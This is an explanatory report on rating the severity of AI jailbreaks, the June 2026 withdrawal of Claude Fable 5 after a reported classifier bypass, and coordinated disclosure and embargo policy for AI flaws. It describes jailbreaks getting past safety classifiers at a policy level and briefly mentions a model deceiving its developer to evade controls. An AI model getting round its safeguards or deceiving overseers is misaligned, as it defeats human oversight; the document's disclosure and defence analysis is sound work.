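Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known method into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the method. A published method gets the highest score for discoverability, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

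The resulting level is a minimum, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it if, for instance, the developer doesn't expect to have a repair soon, or if a narrow method has revealed one very serious vulnerability in widely used software. This is a sensible precaution because developers will apply the scale to their own products, although a developer could still keep the level down by giving low initial scores.

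Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Finding it today would provide no gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the rating would drop to CJS-0 even though the model did the same thing.

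A CJS rating needs a date and a list of the tools that reviewers used for comparison. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a rating fell because the developer improved the safeguards or because a competitor released a better model. The comparison also needs to account for time and effort. If an expert would need a month to find a vulnerability with existing tools, and a jailbroken model finds it in ten minutes, the attacker has gained a great deal even though the vulnerability could already be found.

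### CVSS and another jailbreak score

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the new scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Both combine a few judgements, including how hard an attack is, into one number. But CVSS does not account for what attackers could do without the vulnerability. The overflow in OpenSSL would be just as severe if every other encryption library had one too, because each server that runs OpenSSL is exposed through its own copy. A jailbreak usually endangers people who have never used the model, and fixing it hardly makes them safer if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

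0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, has another way of scoring jailbreaks. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

$$10\times(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.3\,RT+0.3\,FD).$$

$BV$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the method works on, and $BM$ is the share of tested models it works on. $RT$ is how well the method carries over to other subjects, and $FD$ is how dangerous the output is. If 0DIN tests six vendors, a method that works on all of them scores about 2.1 points more than one that works on a single vendor, not counting the $BM$ term.

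| | CVSS basic score | CJS draft | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A vulnerability in a product | A bypass of cybersecurity safeguards | A jailbreak method |
| Range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| Same help available elsewhere | Not counted | Lowers the level, to 0 if there is no gain | Not counted |
| More vendors affected | Not counted | Not a separate measure | Raises the score |
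| Method becomes public | Not counted | Raises the discoverability score | Not counted |

The two jailbreak scores could differ sharply for a prompt that gets the same malicious program out of six equally capable models from six companies. 0DIN's formula would score the prompt as more severe because it works on several vendors' models. Under the CJS draft, each company might argue that its own model added nothing because the other five produce the same program. That would be a bad argument, since the other five models also refuse until somebody jailbreaks them. The draft could prevent it by stating that only help available without a bypass counts as already available.

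The two numbers also suit different uses. 0DIN's formula helps a bounty programme rank methods that it may have to report to many companies. The CJS level is closer to what a government wants to know, which is whether an attacker can now do something new. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria largely match the first three measures in Anthropic's draft.

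### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The CJS draft grew out of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when a company and a government had to judge a jailbreak's severity within hours without a shared scale. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only a few partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. A bypass of those classifiers might give users access to everything Mythos 5 could do, or only to something minor.

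Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday 11 June that his company's researchers had found a bypass, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

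The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. It didn't order a repair. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, and in three earlier opinions it had advised that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

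Export controls are an awkward remedy for a jailbreak because they restrict who may use a model, not what it will do. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's undersecretary for export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review.

The government based its case on the model's capabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", as quoted in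 IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Officials may have had a second worry. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

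There is a reasonable argument for the government's position. A demonstration sets only a lower limit on what a bypass can unlock. If researchers got a few minor results within two days of the release, a foreign intelligence service with more time might get much worse ones. One official said other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. By this reasoning, it was safer to withdraw the model before measuring the severity.

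Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the bypass was narrow. The company said it had seen the method find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that developers cannot meet a requirement for models that nobody can jailbreak.

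By 30 June, Anthropic had better evidence. It acknowledged that Fable had also produced code to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, which it had left out of its earlier statement. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

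These tests are good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves, but less direct evidence about what else the method might unlock. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and the official quoted by Fox Business says the opposite. Anthropic's account is more persuasive because it names the models and the tasks, while the official gave no results. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a withdrawn product to defend. If its findings are right, the bypass gave no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic published soon afterwards. Anthropic also wrote that scale, which is one reason to want someone else to apply it.

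The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and received no details in the first call. A shared severity scale could not settle that disagreement, but it would have given the callers something specific to discuss.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while Fable was still offline. CNAS does not take a side on how severe the bypass was. It attributes the crisis to the lack of a standing process and proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, and the National Security Agency run one. The two agencies would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on other companies' models.

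Each jailbreak would then be rated on four scales. Universality and diffusion are close to breadth and discoverability in Anthropic's draft, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the material is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. The fourth scale, depth, has no counterpart in the draft. It measures whether a method works only for a single answer or keeps working over a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth seems worth adding to the draft because a cyberattack usually takes many steps.

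CNAS proposes matching the response to the severity rating. Responses would range from a patch, to identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. It also suggests helping likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the jailbreak proved hard to stop. Under such a process, testers could have checked in June whether other models gave the same results, and the government would not have had to rely on either Amazon's or Anthropic's account. The testers would not have been entirely independent, however, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

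The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Its letter mentioned "significant progress" with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Lutnick's wording fits two explanations equally well, that the government thought the new safeguards had removed a serious danger or that it had come to accept Anthropic's evidence.

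The new safeguard was the added classifier. Its success rate of over 99% applies only to the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of that method, which would be a harder test, and did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. The user may therefore still get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8 also refuses.

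## Who has to be told

Anthropic could fix the bypass of Claude Fable 5 by itself, because it had trained the model, built the classifiers and controlled access to both. Many flaws have no single owner. Several vendors' models may share a flaw, or one vendor's model may reach the public through a chain of other companies. CERT Coordination Center's *Why this guide* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one." With a trained model, reaching that answer can take a long time, and often nobody is responsible for asking.

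### Failures that several vendors share

In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note about a jailbreak of a single company's model. Three months later it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about two ways of prompting that got past the safeguards of several AI services.

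One prompt can work on several competing vendors' main models, even though the vendors don't normally share those models' code or parameters. This is because they train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach their models to refuse. If one vendor's examples of harmful requests leave out a certain way of disguising them, another vendor's examples probably do too. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable", and say they often occur in systems similar to the one where somebody first noticed them.

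A flaw can affect two models at different rates. Suppose a jailbreak works in 60% of attempts on one model and 5% on another. A reporter who tries it only 20 times on the second model could easily see it fail every time, and wrongly tell that vendor its model isn't affected. Most reporters don't run even that test. Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that reporters may spot a problem in one system but don't look for the same weakness across all the vendors.

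### One flaw along the supply chain

In an invented example of the other problem, a pharmacy's chat assistant sometimes reads "mcg" (micrograms) as milligrams, and so gives a dose a thousand times too high. The pharmacy bought the assistant from a software company, which rents a medical language model from a hosting service. A small firm made that model by fine-tuning a large developer's open-weight base model.

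| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One wrong answer | Nothing |
| Pharmacist | Answers that patients ask about | Whether the pharmacy uses the assistant |
| Software company | Conversations, if it keeps them | Instructions, filters and choice of model |
| Hosting service | Traffic, which it may have no right to read | Which models it offers |
| Fine-tuning firm | Its own training data and tests | The medical model |
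| Base model's developer | Its own tests | The next version, but not the copies already downloaded |

The patient suffers the physical harm but can't recognise or repair the flaw. The pharmacist can recognise it but probably doesn't know that the last three companies in the table exist. The base model's developer could correct the flaw for the most people but is the least likely to hear about it.

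If the pharmacist tells the software company, its engineers can find out where the flaw came from by giving the same prompts to the medical model and the base model. Suppose the medical model gets the unit wrong in 12 of 200 runs. If the base model gets it wrong in 11 of 200, the flaw was probably there before the fine-tuning, and other products built on the base model may have it. If the base model makes no mistakes in 200 runs, its failure rate is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of three, and the fine-tuning most likely introduced the flaw or made it much worse. If neither model fails when tested alone, the engineers should check their own instructions and whatever else the product adds to the prompt.

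The engineers may never run this comparison, because they can protect the pharmacy's customers without it. A simple program that checks every dose against a table of safe ranges would catch most thousandfold errors. Once it works, the software company has little reason to spend time on a flaw in someone else's model. Meanwhile, the same flaw could be in dozens of other products. Carnegie Mellon University warns that products using the same underlying technology can share a flaw.

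Corrections also pass slowly from the developer to users. If the base model's developer publishes a better version, the fine-tuning firm has to repeat its training on it, the hosting service has to offer the result, and the software company has to test the new model and switch. Any of them may decide the old model is good enough. The developer of an open-weight model can't notify everyone affected, because it doesn't know who has downloaded the model. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build models into prominent products without telling the public, which makes it hard to list everyone who would benefit from a report.

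### Shared libraries and protocols

Software security has long had supply chains of this kind. Fort's overflow affected the many products that contain OpenSSL, and Spectre involved makers of chips, operating systems and browsers. Specialists call the handling of such cases multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for it. The protocol describes a case by its states, such as whether a vendor knows about the vulnerability, whether a fix is ready and whether users have installed the fix. These shared states let organisations with different tracking systems agree on how far a case has progressed.

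These states fit the OpenSSL case well, because every product maker could start from the same patch and search its own programs for a copy of the faulty function. A company that uses a fine-tuned model can't search for the flaw this way. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a simple comparison of files won't match the medical model to its base. A company that reaches a model through an API has no file to compare.

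"Fix installed" also describes most model repairs poorly. After a repair, one vendor's model might still give the dangerous answer in 0.1% of runs and another's in 3%. Longpre and colleagues note that machine learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A coordinator could instead record each vendor's failure rate, as long as all the vendors ran the same test.

A jailbreak that works on several vendors' models resembles a weakness in a protocol, which programs can inherit without sharing any code. But a standards body can correct a protocol's specification, which programmers can then follow. The vendors' training methods are similar but have no shared specification to correct, so every vendor has to find its own repair.

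### CERT/CC's experience with AI cases

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, decided in summer 2023 that AI needed its own response team. McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill presented lessons from the team at a security conference in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Householder and several colleagues published a longer account that year, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*.

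In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, CERT's director says the reports have included attacks on algorithms and on data in the supply chain, defects in hardware and software, and scans by people trying to work out which models and frameworks an AI system used. All of the vulnerability reports were still under embargo at the time of the interview. Cattell and colleagues call reports of hardware and software defects "infrastructure reports", and CERT/CC has handled those since long before chatbots.

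The jailbreak notes of 2025 are a better test of the old process. CERT/CC could number the two shared jailbreaks, describe them once and collect the vendors' replies, which a reporter working alone would have struggled to do. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, replied even though CERT/CC lists an American government department as the authority behind its notes. It promised to keep improving its model's protection, but users cannot check that promise the way they could check whether they had installed the versions named in OpenSSL's advisory.

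CERT/CC can only coordinate the cases it hears about. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts did, and they think people who report AI flaws could use these coordinators much more.

### Twelve forms and a thirteenth

The same team compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The forms ranged from seven fields, in one of OpenAI's two, to 53, in the one from the research organisation MITRE. Three systems let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

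The study counted eight of the 12 reporting systems as coordinating with other organisations, but this required only that their operators have a process for sharing reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure. Three of the eight belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted to tell every affected vendor usually had to fill in a different form for each. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

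The team's own form, FLARE-AI, is meant to let a reporter write one report and send it to many places. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the last question ends the normal process. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, and which questions come next.

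If the pharmacist noticed the wrong dose before the patient took it, she would answer no to all three questions, and her report would be about a hazard, a condition that may lead to an incident. The form would leave out the questions about attackers. After she named the product and described the error, the form would list the policies the error might violate and suggest where to send the report.

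She could then just download the report, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI sends reports through the recipients' own software or by email, in a format that computers can sort. Security vulnerabilities go to CERT/CC by default and incidents to incident databases. CERT/CC's analysts review the report and, if it seems warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that use their models. McIlvenny says the analysts can also issue CVE identifiers and publish notes.

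The automatic routing depends on which system the reporter names. The pharmacist would name the pharmacy's assistant, or perhaps the software company, so the base model's developer would hear about the flaw only if someone else traced it to the base model. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared data as future work. The form should already save much effort for jailbreaks of well-known assistants, where the reporter knows the names of all the models. The team tested prototypes with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

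### Who would run a centre, and who would pay

A form can pass on a report, but it can't test the flaw on other models or negotiate with a vendor who ignores the report. Longpre and Appel therefore propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send reports to whoever could act on them, including data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and would set how long to wait before publication. In the pharmacy example, the center's staff could compare the medical model with the base model, which neither the pharmacist nor the software company had a reason to do.

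AI companies already have a smaller arrangement among themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, under which they share vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and information about dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this has helped them improve their models' safety and security.

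A direct exchange between engineers is probably the quickest way to warn another large developer, but it reaches few of the parties in the pharmacy example. In testimony in June, the Forum's executive director named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). DeepSeek, which CERT/CC did reach, isn't on the list, and neither is SpaceXAI. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on this published.

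The companies could fund a centre, as they fund the Forum. They benefit from early warnings and can afford it. But the centre would sometimes have to tell a company's competitors, customers and government about a flaw the company would rather keep quiet, and if funding is voluntary, the company could respond by no longer paying.

Governments could fund the centre instead. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work on Vultron, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that recent federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Public money would reduce the centre's dependence on vendors but make it more dependent on the government of the day. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led within about a day to an order restricting access to two models, so a vendor might now hesitate to send a report to any office close to the Commerce Department. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC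 suggests that government backing doesn't deter every foreign vendor, but it is only one case.

It seems best to combine a public grant for several years, which would cover staff, with compulsory fees from large developers, which would cover testing. No single funder could then close the centre over one unwelcome report. Small fine-tuning firms should probably pay nothing, since the centre needs to hear from them and a fee would discourage them from getting in touch.

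### The risk of a leak

Telling more people makes a report more likely to leak. In a made-up example where each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with twenty. Real recipients are not equally careful, but the added risk is why a reporter might hesitate before selecting every recipient on a form.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, which removes that target, though every recipient still has a copy. Reports can also leak without a break-in. In a message that Greg (2026) quotes on a security mailing list, the software developer Jeremy Stanley pointed out that maintainers now use language models to write fixes and advisories. He worried that public AI services might compromise the secrecy of reports under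 embargo.

The harm from a leak depends on the flaw. Attackers can use a leaked universal jailbreak the same day. They gain almost nothing from learning that an assistant confuses micrograms with milligrams, while some pharmacists who hear about it will check doses more carefully. A coordinator could therefore circulate reports of ordinary errors widely and be cautious only with methods of attack.

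Even with a jailbreak, not everyone needs the same details. A coordinator can first test the method on other vendors' models and send it only to the vendors whose models it works on. A hosting service may need to know only which model to replace. FLARE-AI's design similarly gives developers the full technical details and gives incident databases only what can be public. Telling nobody is also risky, because an attacker may find the same method while the other vendors remain unaware of it.

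### What a reporter risks

To find out whether a jailbreak works on five vendors' models, a researcher has to ask all five for harmful material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this breaks the developers' usage policies. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks, since the same companies often exclude them from their security programmes. Contract terms that ban "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which Longpre and Appel mention, can also cause trouble. A company could read the second ban as forbidding a script that sends one prompt 200 times. In the United States, research on protected systems also carries a risk under copyright law, which has only limited exemptions.

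A researcher who joins a bounty programme gets permission to test but usually has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even resolved ones. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it isn't clear whether someone bound by such an agreement may tell another vendor whose model has the same flaw.

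Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors, though it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the agreements in other programmes to include exceptions for governments and other developers, while still keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret.

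Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, in which a vendor publishes rules for researchers and takes no legal action against them without evidence that they broke the rules. Vendors can reasonably worry that an attacker who gets caught will claim to be doing research. Specific rules would help distinguish researchers from attackers, for instance by forbidding access to other people's data and requiring a prompt report. A vendor might still want to suspend a suspicious account while it investigates.

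Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher testing models from five companies needs five promises, and a hosting service or fine-tuning firm between the researcher and the developer may have its own terms. A vendor also can't promise that a prosecutor will take the same view, so Longpre and colleagues say policymakers should consider, among other things, legal protection for good-faith researchers.

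Anonymous reporting offers some protection in the meantime, but it can prevent the vendor from asking how many runs the reporter made. Longpre and Appel suggest a channel that lets an anonymous reporter keep answering questions while the vendor reproduces and fixes the flaw.

### When the law requires a report

Nearly everything described so far is voluntary, including the sharing of information between AI companies and governments. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage this sharing. Legislators have begun to make some reports compulsory. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as something companies do within a set period after an incident, normally one way, from industry to an authority. Three laws show how compulsory reporting works.

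| Law | Who has to report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

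Under the European law, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The deadlines are outer limits, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

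California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York's reporting duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's parameters or from losing control of a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

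One item in the Californian definition doesn't require any harm. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most flaws would not meet these conditions. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would normally fall outside the law, however dangerous it is, as would a filter that blocks all mail in Welsh.

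The pharmacy assistant would probably not trigger California's law even if a patient died, because a wrong dose is neither a loss of control nor a catastrophe on the scale the law covers. In Europe, once the duty applied, the provider might have to report the death to the authority within ten days if the assistant counted as high-risk and there was at least a reasonable likelihood that it had contributed. If the pharmacist caught the error in time, the provider would have no serious incident to report. In either case, Article 73 would not require the provider to tell the other companies whose products use the same base model.

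## When to publish

Incident-reporting laws specify when a developer must inform an authority. They mostly don't specify when everyone else should hear about a flaw, and whoever found it often decides. In software security, researchers usually wait for an agreed period, the embargo, before publishing a vulnerability. They assume that few attackers know about it yet, and that many more would use it if it were published before a patch existed.

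### Why embargoes have a deadline

An embargo with no end date would suit a slow vendor, because secrecy protects it from complaints as well as attacks. CERT/CC therefore publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Government Technology reported that it adopted this rule in October 2000. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and says a shorter one would bring no benefit. CERT/CC doesn't wait indefinitely for a patch because, in its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and later if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

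Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in software from Google and other companies, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing the details. Project Zero (2019) points out that a researcher can't be sure an attacker hasn't already found the same bug. Attackers do so often enough that a long delay before publication may leave users exposed without their knowing it.

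There is some evidence that publication speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated the effect using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the vulnerability was public. If a vendor had a 2% chance of finishing the patch on any given day, publication would raise that to almost 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20. The estimate covers the effect of publication itself, not the effect of a deadline that threatens it, but a vendor that hurries after publication also has a reason to hurry before the deadline.

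Google's figures are weaker evidence that deadlines work than they look. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero bugs within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 reported since October 2014. Both figures exclude bugs that were still unfixed. The post appeared in February 2015, so a bug reported in December or later could count only if its vendor had fixed it within 90 days. The second figure would therefore have been high even if the deadline had no effect.

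### Shorter deadlines for bugs that AI can find

AI models now find software bugs so quickly that researchers are shortening these periods. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for users to install a patch. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers bugs that the company reports in other people's software. For reports made from January 2027, the policy cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest.

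Both organisations argue that a bug one person finds with AI is increasingly likely to be found by someone else. This happened with two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret no longer protects users much while they install the patch.

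Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure period could harm users by exposing bugs before anyone had fixed them. They also worried that staff would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, and that some vendors would give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period gradually. A vendor of a trained model might respond to a tight deadline by adding a crude filter that also blocks many harmless requests.

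Project Zero's new policy no longer ties the publication date to whether a bug is fixed, which would suit models well. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a vendor about whether a bug was fixed, and the date could depend on the answer. It will still track repairs. If a vendor has reduced a model's rate of dangerous answers from 80% to 35%, the two sides could argue for months about whether that counts as fixed. With a set date, the researcher can publish on that day and report the current rate.

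The argument about rediscovery also applies to jailbreaks, since people can build many of them from simple, public techniques. The argument about patches applies less well, because a vendor repairs a hosted model on its own servers. Attackers therefore receive no patch to study, although they can still probe the repaired model.

### The cost of waiting

A small calculation helps to show when an embargo is worthwhile. Suppose a flaw does $a$ units of harm a day while it is private and $b$ units a day once it is public but unrepaired. The private harm isn't zero, because some attackers may already know about the flaw or ordinary users may run into it. If the vendor repairs the flaw on day $R$ and the researcher publishes on day $D$, no later than the repair, the total harm until then is

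$$aD+b(R-D).$$

If $a=1$, $b=5$ and $R=30$, waiting for the repair leads to 30 units of harm, and publishing immediately leads to 150. Each day of waiting prevents four units of harm, so the researcher should wait all 30 days.

Publication may also speed up the repair. If it made the vendor two and a half times as fast, roughly as Arora and colleagues estimated, the repair would come on day 12 and immediate publication would cause a total harm of 60, still twice the harm from waiting. Immediate publication does less harm than waiting only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases the daily harm.

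Threatening to publish can reduce the total harm even if the vendor misses the deadline. Suppose a flaw does one unit of harm a day before it is published and five a day afterward. A vendor under no pressure would take 200 days to fix it, and the flaw would do 200 units of harm. With a 45-day deadline, the vendor hurries and finishes on day 60. The flaw then does 45 units of harm before publication and 75 in the 15 days after it, or 120 in total.

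The calculation also supports the recent move to shorter deadlines. If rediscovery became so common that $a$ rose from 1 to 4, waiting 30 days would lead to a total harm of 120. Immediate publication would be slightly better if it brought the repair forward to day 20, because the total harm would be 100.

Severity alone doesn't change the decision. If every attack did twice as much damage, both totals would double and waiting would still be better. Project Zero doesn't set its disclosure dates by severity for a similar reason. Silvanovich explains that a bug's severity affects how much damage attackers can do with it, but not how likely they are to find it.

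### When waiting stops paying

Many flaws in models don't fit the assumptions of the first example, and the result can then change completely.

| Situation | Daily harm while private | Daily harm once public | Days until repair | Cost of waiting | Cost of publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers know, repair coming | 1 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Attackers already know | 5 | 5 | 30 | 150 | 150 |
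| Users can protect themselves | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| No repair for a year | 1 | 5 | 365 | 365 | 1,825 |
| No repair for a year, but users can adapt in 20 days | 1 | 5, then 0.2 | 365 | 365 | 169 |

If attackers already know about a flaw, keeping it secret has no benefit, so publication is better if it helps even a few users or speeds up the repair at all. Software disclosure policies allow for this. Anthropic gives a vendor only seven days when someone is already exploiting a bug, and Project Zero may publish details that others have made public.

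Users can protect themselves from many flaws that involve no attacker. Pharmacists, for example, could start checking doses as soon as they learned that the pharmacy assistant confuses micrograms with milligrams, so a 30-day embargo would only prolong the danger. The researcher should still tell the vendor, but can do so on the day of publication.

A warning helps only people who can act on it. In 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to "use a different browser" because of a vulnerability in the most popular one. Switching browsers takes a few minutes, but CERT/CC notes that advice to use a different bank or drive a different car would be much harder to follow. Similarly, a hospital can switch off a sepsis model's alerts, but a patient can't choose which model the hospital uses.

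Even when no repair is coming, publication makes the harm five times worse if it only helps attackers, as the fourth row shows. The last row assumes that users take 20 days to add their own protection or change products, after which the daily harm falls to 0.2. Publication then causes less than half as much harm as a year of silence. With these numbers, waiting is better if the repair will arrive within 120 days, and publishing is better if it will take longer.

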